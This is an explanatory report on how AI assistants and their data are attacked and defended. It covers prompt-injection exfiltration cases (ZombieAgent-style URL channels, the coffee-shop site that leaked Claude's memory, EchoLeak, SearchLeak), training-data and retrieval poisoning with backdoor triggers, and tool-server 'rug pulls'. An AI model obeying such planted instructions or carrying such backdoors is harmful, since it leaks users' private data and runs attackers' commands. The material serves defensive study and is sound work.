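In January 2026 OpenAI described the more general design behind such a check, which tests whether the exact address was already public rather than whether the site is reputable. OpenAI had considered a list of well-known sites but found it insufficient, because redirects can carry a request from a trusted site to an attacker's, and a strict list produces so many warnings that people may stop reading them.

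The check relies on a crawler, a program that explores the public web and records the addresses it finds, as a search engine does. The crawler has no access to conversations, accounts or other personal data. Before ChatGPT opens an address without the user's involvement, the system looks for that exact address in the crawler's index. If the address is there, ChatGPT opens it. If not, the system either has ChatGPT try another site or warns the user that the link is unverified and may contain information from the conversation. The user can then decide whether to open the link.

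The reasoning is that an address cannot contain a user's secret if it was on the public web before the conversation and independently of it. Suppose planted text makes the model add a customer's phone number to an address on the attacker's site. No crawler has seen that address, because it did not exist until the model wrote it. The argument requires an index built independently of users' traffic, because an index that learned addresses from that traffic could include the ones that leaked their data.

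The check also stops harmless requests. A public index will not contain a private link to a shared document or a page that went online a few minutes ago, so the user will have to approve these requests. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* adds that, as far as its author understands, ChatGPT treats an address that the user types into the chat as safe for that session.

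OpenAI says the check is meant only to prevent an agent from quietly leaking a user's data through the address itself. It does not establish that a page is accurate or free of hostile instructions, and a page full of planted text will pass if the crawler has visited it. The check therefore works like a very large allowlist but does almost nothing to protect the model from what it reads. OpenAI presents it as one layer of defence alongside others, such as training the model to resist prompt injection and monitoring what it does.

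Even the narrow guarantee has a gap, which follows from the same idea as ZombieAgent. An attacker can publish a set of ordinary pages, wait for the crawler to record them and assign a meaning to each. According to Embrace The Red, OpenAI acknowledges this in its technical paper. The capacity of such a channel is easy to calculate. If the model chooses one of *N* addresses each time and opens *k* of them, the attacker can distinguish

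$$N^k$$

different messages. With 36 pages, one for each letter and digit, four visits give 36⁴ = 1,679,616 possible sequences, which is more than enough to convey a six-digit login code. With 1,000 pages, two visits are enough.

Embrace The Red suggests keeping a copy of each page for a few minutes, or refusing to open the same address twice in a session. Either measure would make it hard to leak a long document through 36 pages, but would hardly protect the login code, because four different pages out of the 36 can still be opened in 36 × 35 × 34 × 33 = 1,413,720 sequences. The attack is also difficult because requests may arrive in the wrong order and the model has to follow a complicated instruction reliably. Embrace The Red still considers the design a significant improvement, but warns that developers have to apply it everywhere. OpenAI's first address check, introduced in December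 2023, was missing from its apps for Macs and iPhones.

### The gap in Claude's web fetch

Anthropic's rule for web fetch depended on where an address had appeared and did not require the address to be public. In July 2026, Claude could open an address from the user, from search results or from a page it had already fetched. That month Ayush Paul, a security researcher, showed that fetched pages were an unsafe source. Willison (2026), in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*, explains that an attacker who controlled one page could supply all the addresses that followed.

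Paul built a website for an invented coffee shop, with linked pages where each link stood for a letter. He wrote on the site that Claude had to follow these links to reach the user's profile. Claude used them to spell out the user's name, home city and employer, which it knew from its memory of earlier conversations. Paul set up the site to show the instructions only to Claude, a form of cloaking that made them harder for people to discover.

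Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally. It closed the gap by no longer letting web fetch follow links in fetched pages. This stops an attacker from using those links to supply new addresses, but it also makes web fetch less useful, because Claude can no longer go from a table of contents to a chapter unless the chapter's address also turns up in a search or the user provides it.

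ZombieAgent and the coffee-shop site defeated different rules, both of which prevented the model from writing an address but let untrusted text determine which addresses it could choose from. OpenAI accepts addresses in fetched pages if its crawler has recorded them. Anthropic's fix excludes them all and does not depend on an index, but an attacker who gets enough pages into the search results might still be able to offer the model a choice of addresses.

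### Allowed services that fetch other addresses

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's email and documents, relied on a content security policy to limit which images a browser could load from its answers. Researchers twice found an allowed Microsoft service that would open any address on request.

Aim Labs, a security research group, discovered the first case, EchoLeak, in January 2025. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack. The attacker sent an employee an ordinary-looking email with instructions that Microsoft's injection filter did not recognise. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal files and put an image in its answer, with private data in the image's address. Because the browser would have refused to load an image from the attacker's domain, the address pointed to a Microsoft Teams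 preview service, which was on the allowlist and fetched the attacker's address itself. The employee did not have to click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the public disclosure in June, and reported no evidence that anyone had used it in a real attack.

In June 2026, the security company Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, an attack that relied on Bing's image search. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes a link to a genuine Microsoft address whose query contained instructions for Copilot. When a user clicked the link, Copilot searched their mailbox and put what it found into the address of an image. The browser was allowed to contact Bing, and Bing fetched the image from the attacker's server to analyse it. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and has patched it.

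Repeating the check at every redirect would not have helped in either case. In a redirect, the browser receives the second address and can compare it with the list. Here the browser made only one request, to an approved host. A Microsoft server made the next one, following its own rules rather than the browser's policy.

Taler advises organisations to review their allowlists for any domain with a service that fetches addresses supplied by visitors. This is a lot of work for a large company's domains, which may host hundreds of services. Narrower entries leave fewer services to review. The entry that let SearchLeak through covered every subdomain of `bing.com`, although Copilot presumably needed only some of them. The owner of a fetching service can also give it its own allowlist, so that it opens only the addresses its legitimate users need.

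SearchLeak also exploited a timing mistake. Microsoft disabled dangerous image code in Copilot's answers only after each answer was complete. Browsers display an answer while it is still arriving, so the image had already loaded. A check on embedded addresses has to run before the browser receives them.

### Network controls compared with instructions to the model

All these checks run outside the model. The easier alternative is to tell the model to ignore instructions in web pages and rely on it never to make the harmful request. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in an experiment at eBay. They gave a small open model, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, a secret key and a tool for making web requests. The user always asked for a summary of a page that contained an instruction to send the key to the attacker.

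The researchers varied where the instruction appeared (title, description, body or link text), whether the model reached the page directly or through redirects, and whether the model was told to send the key whole or in four pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times. In 423 of the 480 runs, or 88%, the model sent a request to the attacker's server. In 95% of these successful attacks the visible answer looked harmless, so a filter on answers would have missed them. In 120 runs with harmless pages, the model never contacted that server.

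The researchers compared the defences using the simplest successful attack, in which the body of the page contained the instruction and the key was sent whole.

| Defence | Runs in which the model tried to send data | Runs in which data got out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Warning in the system prompt | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Markers around web text | 100% | 100% |
| Warning and markers | 56.7% | 56.7% |
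| Domain allowlist | 100% | 0% |
| Filter for suspicious addresses | 83.3% | 0% |
| Filter for words such as "password" | 23.3% | 0% |
| Filter for random-looking text | 0% | 0% |

The markers alone did not help, which fits the evidence that models do not reliably follow labels on their input. The warning helped, but data still got out in 20 of 30 runs. With both the warning and the markers, data got out in 17 runs, a difference small enough to be chance. With the allowlist in place, the model tried to send the key in every run, but no attempt succeeded.

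That last result was to be expected, because the attacker's domain was not among the four on the list and any working allowlist would have blocked it. The experiment confirms that an allowlist still works when the model has been completely fooled, but it doesn't measure how often real attackers find a way through an approved domain. Lan and colleagues acknowledge this and name redirects on trusted sites and compromised legitimate domains as ways around a list.

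The results for the other filters are harder to interpret. The filter for suspicious addresses, which the researchers call redirect detection, blocks any address whose path contains certain words. One of these words, "collect", appears in the paper's examples of attack addresses, but a real attacker would choose another word. The share of attempts also fell to 23.3% and 0% under the last two filters, which is odd because they act only after the model has written its request. The researchers suggest that the model avoided random-looking text while the filter was active, but their description of the filter does not include any warning to the model.

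The experiment favoured the attacker, with the key in plain view and almost no safety instructions at the start. Tests by Ye and colleagues showed that newer models resist plain commands like these far better. Lan and colleagues argue that more capable models could be more vulnerable because they follow instructions more faithfully, but they tested only one model. The percentages for the warning and the markers would probably be quite different on a current assistant. The figure for the allowlist should not change, because comparing a host with four entries gives the same result whichever model wrote the request.

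An allowlist can also block requests that a content filter would miss, because it checks the host a request is going to, whatever the request contains. In the runs where the model was to send the key in four pieces, each piece was four characters long and could pass for routine technical data, so a filter that looks for complete keys would miss it. Part of the key appeared in the first request in only 26.3% of these runs, compared with 96.7% when the key was to be sent whole.

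## Source controls on training data and document indexes

Developers have time to check stored data before a model reads it, but not when an assistant opens a live web page. However, mistakes in stored data last longer. They remain in a model until someone retrains it, and in a retrieval index until someone deletes the bad document.

### Filtering a web corpus by source

Nobody can review every site in a web crawl, so developers usually start with everything the crawler collected and remove what they don't want. Besides a blocklist, they use simple rules to discard pages that are too short or repetitive, a language detector to discard pages in unwanted languages, and a classifier to discard pages it scores as low quality.

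In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) measured how often text planted in a website's comments would survive the filtering of training data. They scanned 181,857 crawled pages for comment sections and replaced visitors' comments in stored copies with short texts of their own. They then ran the copies through the filters of Dolma 3, an open training set from the Allen Institute for AI.

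| Stage | Share that gets through |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment survives the conversion of the page to plain text | 71.9% |
| The page passes the blocklist and the rules on length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% |

Multiplying the rows gives about a 0.13% chance that an attempt to plant a comment on a randomly chosen page gets the comment into the training set.

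A blocklist can do little about such comments, because they appear on ordinary sites that no list would include. The study gives one figure for the blocklist and the other simple rules together, so the blocklist's own effect is unknown. The quality classifier scores the whole page, so a planted comment can enter the training set if it appears below a decent article. Replacing genuine comments with planted ones had no significant effect on a page's chance of inclusion.

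Advertisements are less of a problem in training data than on a live site because Common Crawl, the public archive that most open training sets draw on, stores a page before its scripts have loaded any ads. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. When Graf and colleagues tried this, it removed artificial-looking strings but kept about two thirds of the planted claims.

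A finer source rule would treat the article and its comments as separate sources. Graf and colleagues suggest stripping comments before the other filters run, or giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. Either measure would lose some useful text, since the best answer to a technical question is sometimes in a reader's comment.

A developer can instead use only curated or licensed collections, which amounts to an allowlist. A licence from a news publisher or a scientific press gives the developer a named supplier, a contract and a fixed delivery of files. The delivery may leave out strangers' comments, but it still includes whatever the publisher accepted by mistake, such as a contributed article with invented facts. The developer also gives up a great deal of text, since Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available in Dolma 3 and all of those in two other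 open training sets, DCLM and FineWeb.

### Datasets that change after someone checks them

Carefully selected sources can still supply bad data if their content changes between selection and download. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) shows two ways to exploit this.

They first targeted image datasets such as LAION-400M. Its maintainers publish the web addresses and captions of some 400 million images, but not the images themselves, because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. Anyone who buys a lapsed domain on the list can therefore choose which images later downloaders receive from it, but can't change the captions, which are part of the published list.

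An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, by buying expired domains for $60 a year. Newer datasets were vulnerable from the start. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, so 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains when it was released in August 2022. Those domains together cost less than $1,000.

The attack can only do harm if people still download these datasets, so the researchers bought six expired domains from each one, answered every request with an error message and logged the visitors. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also simulated the damage by training an image model on a copy of LAION-400M with 1,000 altered images, or 0.00025% of the total. The model misclassified a chosen picture as intended in 60% of attempts. Attempts to make a safety filter flag a harmless picture as unsafe succeeded more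 than 90% of the time. They searched two datasets for signs of a real attack and found none.

The second target was Wikipedia. Its volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on snapshots, which Wikipedia produces on a published schedule. The English snapshot begins on the 1st and 20th of each month and goes through the articles in a fixed order. Carlini and colleagues used earlier snapshots to predict when the process would reach a given article, mostly to within half an hour. A bad edit made just before that moment stays in the snapshot even if a volunteer soon removes it from the live page.

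The researchers calculated from past edits, without making any themselves, that an attacker could have got bad text into 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles. The median for 36 language editions was 8.2%, and the highest was 25.3%. Real attackers would achieve less, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and bans abusive accounts. The rates for other languages matter because training sets in those languages tend to rely more on Wikipedia than English ones do.

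### What hashes and delays can fix

Dataset maintainers can guard against lapsed domains by publishing a cryptographic hash of each image next to its address. The downloading program then discards any file whose hash does not match. This stops the attack if the maintainers computed the hashes before a domain's new owner swapped any images.

A strict hash check also discards many harmless images, because website owners crop, resize and re-encode their pictures. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions, a 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hashes. A strict check would have discarded the other 1.8 million. A perceptual hash, which tolerates small changes to an image, would keep more of them. Carlini and colleagues advise against relying on one, because an attacker can alter an image enough to mislead a model without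 changing its perceptual hash.

Adoption was partial. Six datasets, including LAION-400M, added image hashes after the researchers contacted their maintainers. The researchers also added a hash check to img2dataset, the most popular download tool, but users have to turn it on. Three large datasets released after the paper first appeared had no hashes. Two older face datasets already had them, but most of the scripts people used to download those datasets did not check the hashes, so people using those scripts were not protected.

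For Wikipedia, the researchers proposed taking the articles in random order over a longer period. Editors need 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, so if the snapshot took 24 hours, a bad edit made at a random time would miss about

$$1 - \frac{2.5}{24} \approx 90\%$$

of the articles. A more thorough remedy is to hold each snapshot back for a day and apply the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Editors undo about 50% of the edits they eventually revert within five minutes and about 90% within a day, so a day's wait would cut the vandalism in a snapshot by a factor of five. An attacker could still choose a quiet article or a language with few editors, and a delay does nothing about a false statement that no editor notices. Wikimedia acknowledged the problem, but the paper reports no change to the snapshots.

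### The 250-document study

Whether these gaps matter depends on how much bad data it takes to harm a model. Earlier experiments on language models assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. On that assumption, the largest models are the hardest to poison, because 0.1% of their training data is an enormous amount of text.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The researchers, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tried to give models a backdoor that would make them write gibberish after a particular trigger and behave normally otherwise. Each planted document contained normal text, then the trigger, then random gibberish.

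The researchers trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). Larger models normally train on more text, so the largest trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into the training text. They trained 72 models in total, including repeats and extra runs in which the smaller models trained on half or double the usual amount of text.

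They measured success by how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of 50 already means visibly damaged text. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 planted documents, but the attack failed with 100. With 250, the attack worked just as well on the largest model as on the smallest, even though the planted documents' share of the training text was more than twenty times smaller (0.00016% versus 0.0035%).

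Other tests gave similar results. One backdoor made an existing model switch from English to German. The researchers added another while fine-tuning a model to refuse harmful requests. It made the model comply with those requests when the trigger was present. In the fine-tuning test, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many planted examples the attack needed.

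The study has important limits. Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour that is of little use to most attackers. The researchers did not test whether a backdoor planted at the start of training survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

### Why lowering the share is not enough

If the count decides whether a backdoor works, a policy that only lowers the share of bad data may achieve nothing. A developer who doubles the amount of clean text halves the share of planted documents but still trains on every one of them. Filtering helps only to the extent that it removes the planted documents themselves. If an attacker plants *M* documents and a fraction *q* of them passes the filters, the expected number in the training set is

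$$n = qM$$

Suppose an attacker plants 10,000 documents and the developer wants to let in no more than 100, the number that failed in the experiment by Souly and colleagues. The filters have to catch at least 99% of them. Filters that caught 95% would let in 500, twice the 250 that the attack needed. They would still make the attack harder, because the attacker would have to plant 5,000 documents to get 250 into the training set.

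The survival rates for comments give a rough idea of the effort an attack takes. At 0.13% per attempt, an attacker needs about 190,000 attempts to get 250 comments into the training set. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting. An attacker who first picked out the pages with comment sections would need only about 6,300 attempts, because roughly 4% of the comments on such pages survive. Both estimates are based on the sites accepting every post. The researchers worked on stored pages and could not see the live sites' spam protection, so the true numbers are probably higher.

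Some damage does depend on the share. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) examines how much worse a model becomes at predicting clean text when a fraction ε of its training tokens is corrupt:

$$\Delta(\varepsilon) = \frac{P_{\text{poisoned}}(\varepsilon)}{P_{\text{clean}}} - 1$$

Here *P* is the model's perplexity on clean text. A policy that lowers the share should limit this general loss of quality. The rate at which the loss grows with ε depends on the model's size and how long it has trained, so a share that is tolerable for one model may be too high for another.

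*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether a more dangerous backdoor survives later training. The researchers trained models of up to 4 billion parameters from scratch on text that contained planted documents, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The most effective documents stated a false rule in ordinary prose, linking a trigger to a command that would run the attacker's software.

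With 0.1% of the training text poisoned, the largest agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of test requests when the trigger was an ordinary-looking phrase in the user's own request. The figure was 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string, which an attacker would have to plant where the agent reads it. General ability tests did not reveal the poisoning, because the poisoned models scored about the same as clean ones.

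These results also show that 250 documents are not enough for every backdoor. In this experiment, a 0.1% share was roughly 500,000 planted documents. When Hu and colleagues used only 2,500 documents and the rare trigger, success fell from 20.0% to 1.4% in a single series of runs. The agent never issued the command without the trigger, so this weak effect was probably real. With the ordinary trigger and the same planted documents, success rose with model size, from 13.1% for the smallest model to 51.9% and then 92.7%.

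Later training is better at removing planted opinions. Graf and colleagues trained models on texts that praised one company over a rival, again at 0.1% of the training text. Their largest model (1.3 billion parameters) favoured the praised company in 71.5% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. After ordinary instruction training, the figures were 54.0% and 51.3%. Later training may therefore undo the effects of some kinds of bad data that the source filters missed, but a developer can't assume it will.

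### Who can add to a retrieval index

A retrieval index is much smaller than a training set, and its operator can usually find out who put each document there. But many operators never deliberately decide who may add documents. At the furniture company, someone decides to index a shared folder, and from then on everyone who can edit that folder can put text in front of the assistant. If the company shares the folder with its timber supplier, the supplier's staff can do this too. If the help desk saves incoming emails there, anyone with an email account can.

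The basic control is an allowlist of the places the indexing software may copy documents from, and a short list of people who can write to those places. Material from outsiders can go into a holding area until an employee approves it. A waiting period helps for the same reason a delayed Wikipedia snapshot does, as long as someone reads the new documents during that time.

Each document also needs a record of its source. Indexing software normally cuts documents into short passages, and it must copy the record to each one so that the company can find them all if it later drops the source.

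### How few planted passages win a search

The search software compares the user's question with the stored passages and gives the model the closest matches, often five or ten. A planted passage therefore competes only with passages on the same subject, and even a million documents on other subjects would not make the model less likely to receive it.

*PoisonedRAG* (2024) was an early demonstration of this weakness. According to *RevPRAG* (2024), a later paper on detecting such attacks, *PoisonedRAG* treated the writing of planted text as an optimisation problem whose goal was to make the model give an answer the attacker had chosen. The attack succeeds only if the search retrieves the text and the model bases its answer on it.

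Newer tests show how easily search selects planted documents. In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026), researchers planted five documents per question in a scientific collection and a medical one (0.10–0.14% of each). On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, search quality fell from 0.465 to 0.183 in the scientific collection and from 0.267 to 0.160 in the medical one. Every attacked search of the scientific collection returned at least one planted document, though 54.7% of these searches also returned genuine evidence.

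A model may retrieve the right answer and still give the wrong one. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about building rules. When researchers planted one passage per question, the system cited it in all 225 test records, alongside three or four genuine references. When they planted five per question, the system also cited more genuine references, about seven per answer, but the planted share of the references rose from 22% to 42% and the attack succeeded more often.

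Giving the model more passages helps against a single planted document. *TRIS* (2026) reports tests in which the model received 50 passages for each question. One planted document never produced the attacker's answer, but two did so in 47% of cases and five in 66%. In *Confundo* (2026), by contrast, a single planted text of about 32 words made two models give the attacker's answer 88% of the time. The tests used different attacks and search settings, so an operator can't use them to determine how many planted passages are safe to tolerate.

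### Weighting passages by the reliability of their source

An operator who records the source of each passage can use that record when ranking search results. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) multiplies a passage's relevance by a reliability score for its source. For example, a planted forum post with a relevance of 0.9 and a source reliability of 0.3 would score 0.27, while a page from the supplier with a relevance of 0.6 and a source reliability of 0.8 would score 0.48. The supplier's page would rank first even though the forum post matches the question better.

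Hwang, Park and colleagues (*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, 2024) propose RA-RAG, which estimates reliability scores by comparing the sources with each other, without manual fact-checking.

RA-RAG first divides the index by source. It then asks the language model the same test questions for each source, letting the model read only passages from that source. If the passages do not support an answer, RA-RAG replaces it with "I don't know". It also groups differently worded answers that mean the same thing.

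Next, the sources vote. Let $\hat{y}_i$ be the answer from source *i* and $v_i$ the weight of that source, which is 1 for every source at the start. The winning answer is the one with the greatest total weight behind it:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{u} \sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i\, \mathbb{1}(\hat{y}_i = u)$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ stands for 1 if the source gave answer *u* and for 0 if it did not. The method then scores each source by how often it agreed with the winners, leaving out the questions it could not answer:

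$$\hat{w}_i = \frac{\text{answers from source } i \text{ that match the winning answer}}{\text{questions that source } i \text{ answered}}$$

The new weight is $v_i = N\hat{w}_i - 1$, where *N* is the number of sources. A source that agrees with the winners only one time in *N*, roughly the rate expected from guessing among *N* answers, gets a weight of zero. The vote and the scoring repeat until the weights settle. When a real user asks a question, the system checks sources from most to least reliable until it has found a set number with relevant information, then takes a vote among them.

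To test RA-RAG, Hwang and colleagues built artificial sources from three collections of questions and answers. Each source covered 60% of the questions. In one version the sources' accuracy varied around an average of 60%, and in a harsher one every source was right either 90% or 10% of the time. For each collection, the researchers used 200 questions to estimate the sources' reliability and 1,400 others to measure final accuracy. They report that when the sources differed in reliability, RA-RAG consistently did better than the methods they compared it with, including ordinary retrieval and a vote with equal weights.

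Other methods use existing reliability signals. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025), a method for web search, can treat a page's position in the search results as a sign of its reliability. Its mathematical guarantee holds, under certain assumptions, as long as the number of corrupted documents stays below a limit, so its operator, like the developer of a training set, must consider how many bad documents get in.

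### When several sources copy one error

RA-RAG relies on agreement, so it fails when the sources are not independent. An invented example shows how copying affects the weights. The furniture company puts ten test questions to five sources, A to E. A and B answer all ten correctly, while C, D and E each get six right and four wrong.

| | Estimated accuracy of A and B | Weight of A and B | Estimated accuracy of C, D and E | Weight of C, D and E |
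|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, D and E never give the same wrong answer | 100% | 4 | 60% | 2 |
| C, D and E copy the same faulty catalogue | 60% | 2 | 100% | 4 |

In the first case, the two correct answers from A and B outvote every scattered error, and the estimates are exactly right. In the second, three identical wrong answers outvote two correct ones on four questions. The method then counts A and B as wrong on those questions and lowers their weights, so the wrong answers win by twelve to four in the next round, and further rounds do not correct the mistake.

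*Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) describes earlier research that detects copying by looking for false values that sources share. The paper itself deals with the same problem among AI agents that share a base model. If two catalogues both give the right length for a plank, they may have measured it separately, but if both give the same odd wrong length, one probably copied the other. The system can then give the copied evidence less weight. If it counted C, D and E as one source, A and B would win by two votes to one.

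The system has to know which values are false before it can use them to detect copying, but the vote was meant to find that out. Looking for similar wording is easier but misses rewritten copies. For *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026), researchers created 588 documents that pushed particular sides of debates, and a strict test for near-duplicates flagged none of them. The same test flagged six of 1,478 human-written documents, and two of those six were empty.

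Checks for suspicious repetition have the opposite weakness. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) presents a detector that looks for the same suspect answer across several retrieved passages. It works best against coordinated attacks and becomes less sensitive with fewer planted passages, so it may miss an attacker who needs only one.

An attacker could also earn a high weight for a timber site by keeping it accurate for a year, and then change one bank account number on it. The ten test questions would not reveal the change, and there might be no other source to check the number against. For facts like that, the company does better to decide in advance which single source may supply them, as the hospital in the earlier example does with doses, than to combine answers from several sources by weight.

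## Monitoring third-party content after it has been approved

Approval only records what a source was like on the day somebody reviewed it. If a timber site stays accurate for a year and then changes one bank account number, no review done before the change will catch it. An organisation that relies on the site must therefore keep checking it, which takes little work for a short list of pages but a great deal for the open web. Checking also works only if the site shows the monitor the same page as the assistant.

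### How an approval goes out of date

Most changes to approved content are ordinary edits, such as a paragraph that the site's owner copies from a business partner. Some sites change owners, like the expired domains that Carlini and colleagues bought. Attackers also break into sites, and a hacked site keeps its address and reputation, so a rule based on either still accepts it.

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched web pages from October 2025 for instructions aimed at AI systems, then looked up older copies of the affected pages. They found copies from about a year earlier for 8,620 pages, and 5,672 of those copies already contained such instructions. The same search found none in the other 2,948 (34%), so a reviewer checking for them in October 2024 would probably have approved those pages. Because the study started from pages that contained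 instructions in October 2025, the 34% does not measure how often clean pages later acquire them.

Tool servers can change even more quietly. A tool server is a program that offers an assistant functions, such as the currency converter in the furniture company's example. When the assistant connects, the server sends a list of its tools with a plain-language description of each. The model reads these descriptions to decide when and how to use a tool, so an outsider's text goes straight into its input. The user typically accepts a tool once. If the assistant's software stores only the tool's name, the server can send a different description the next day, such as one with an instruction to attach a customer's file to every conversion request, and the software will not prompt the user again. Security researchers call this a "rug pull", and a dishonest operator can do it without breaking into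 any system.

### A monitoring loop

Suppose the furniture company has approved 200 web pages for its assistant. For each page, it stores the full code, the plain text that the assistant receives and the date of approval. A monitoring program fetches each page again at regular intervals.

How often the program checks an approved page should depend on the harm a bad version could do. If a page can become harmful at any moment and the program checks it every 24 hours, a bad version will be up for 12 hours on average before the next check. That may be acceptable for a guide to wood finishes, but if the page contains bank details, the program should check it each time the assistant is about to use it.

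The program compares the new copy with the approved one, which is the only check that can catch an altered account number. For a fixed dataset, it can compare cryptographic hashes. Most web pages change too often for that, so it compares their text and ignores parts that change constantly, such as dates and advertisements. But an attacker can put text in any part it ignores, so the company should exclude as little as possible and track important values such as account numbers separately.

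The program then scans the changed content for hidden text and for phrases addressed to an AI system. Khodayari and colleagues found that injections hidden in ordinary page elements most often used text with little contrast against its background, text behind another element or text outside the visible area. Hidden text alone is weak evidence of an injection, because legitimate sites also hide menus and screen-reader labels.

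The scan also has to run the page's scripts and wait for them to finish. *Fooling AI Agents* (2026), by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a scam advertisement with 24 separate prompt injection attempts on one page. A script assembled some of the planted text only after a delay, so a quick scanner would have finished before that text appeared.

If the program finds something suspicious, it quarantines the new version so the assistant can't read it. The assistant can keep using the last approved copy of a page that stays accurate for a long time, such as a guide to wood finishes, but not one that goes out of date quickly, such as a price list. A person then reviews the differences between the two versions. If the change is harmless, the new version becomes the approved one. If not, the company removes the page, traces any copies in its retrieval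 index and warns the site's owner, whose site may have been hacked without their knowledge. Reviewers should also sometimes compare a page with the version that was first approved, since a series of small edits can turn it into something nobody would have approved.

### Pinning a tool server to one version

A company that runs a tool server on its own machines can pin it, which means installing one exact version, checking its hash and refusing updates until someone has reviewed them.

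Pinning also delays fixes. When Anthropic fixed the flaw in how Claude Code matched trusted domains, a company that had pinned an earlier version would have kept the flaw until it approved the update. A company with 20 tool servers, each updated twice a month, would also spend 20 hours a month on reviews if each review took half an hour. One compromise is to review security fixes immediately and hold other updates back for a week or two, in case another user discovers that one is malicious.

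The company cannot pin the currency converter, because another firm runs it and can change its code at any time. The company can store a hash of each tool's name, description and expected inputs, and block the tool if any of them changes. This catches a rug pull, but correcting a spelling mistake also blocks the tool until somebody looks at it. Comparing hashes does not detect a server that keeps the same description and starts returning false exchange rates. To catch that, the company has to check the output, for example against a second provider.

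### Planted instructions in 1.2 billion web addresses

How much monitoring is worth doing depends partly on how common planted text is. To estimate this, Khodayari and colleagues used about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, covering 1.2 billion URLs on 24.8 million hosts. They compiled 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, mostly variants of a command to disregard earlier instructions, and searched every page for them.

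The phrases matched 27,860 times. Many matches came from tutorials or articles about prompt injection, so two reviewers sorted them. They labelled near-identical cases in groups and examined unresolved cases individually. They accepted matches in HTTP headers, the lines a server sends before the page, as injections without further checks. This left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about 8 pages in a million and one host in 87,000.

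| Who placed the text | Injections | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site's operator | 9,731 (80.6%) | 7,491 | 179 |
| Contributors, for example in job advertisements | 2,124 (17.6%) | 2,058 | 25 |
| Visitors, for example in comments | 220 (1.8%) | 127 | 81 |

Operators account for most of the injections partly because one server setting can add the same line to every page. An organisation that approves whole sites can learn more from the number of hosts. On 106 of the 285 hosts (37%), the injected text came from someone other than the operator, although visitors wrote less than 2% of the injections.

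Few of these texts tried to steal anything. The researchers added results from Censys and Shodan, two services that scan machines connected to the internet, which brought the total to 15,387 injections. More than half tried to disrupt AI systems, typically by making them produce nonsense. Thousands of others told AI systems not to reuse the site's content or tried to expose automated visitors. Only 13 tried to extract secrets. The 1,521 that sought favourable treatment, such as a good review or a product recommendation, are more relevant to a company comparing suppliers.

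About 87% of the injections were invisible to people. Most of these were in places that a browser never displays, such as headers, code comments and descriptions meant for search engines. The figure may be somewhat too high because it includes text whose contrast with the background was below 4.5, an accessibility threshold that some readable text fails. Where an injection is hidden also affects which assistants receive it. For example, an assistant whose fetching tool discards headers would never read the 5,408 injections found in headers in the Common Crawl sample.

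The researchers call the injections highly durable. Of the pages with older copies, 93% already had planted instructions three months earlier, 77% six months earlier and 66% a year earlier. This method cannot detect injections that appeared and vanished before October 2025, so it overstates how long a typical one lasts. When the researchers revisited pages in January 2026, 34% of the injections in ordinary page elements were gone, including some in job listings that had closed. A monitor that checks once a quarter could miss short-lived injections.

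The study's count is only a lower bound. Its search phrases miss most injections in other languages or in unusual wording, and the search did not cover instructions inside images. Common Crawl also leaves out most pages that require a login. Most importantly, the count covers only instructions, so it would not include a page with a false price or a forged account number.

### Are popular sites cleaner?

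An organisation that builds its allowlist from a popularity ranking hopes that well-known sites carry less contaminated text. The evidence partly supports this for planted instructions. Khodayari and colleagues compared their results with the Tranco ranking and found lower rates among the 10,000 most popular domains, whatever their topic. Rates rose sharply below rank 100,000.

The exceptions are sites for job listings, web hosting, shopping and phone services. Some of these categories had higher rates even among the top 1,000 domains or between ranks 10,000 and 50,000. The researchers suggest that attackers have an economic motive to target these sites. Another likely reason is that job boards, hosting services and marketplaces publish what their customers write. Banking and air travel sites had comparatively low rates.

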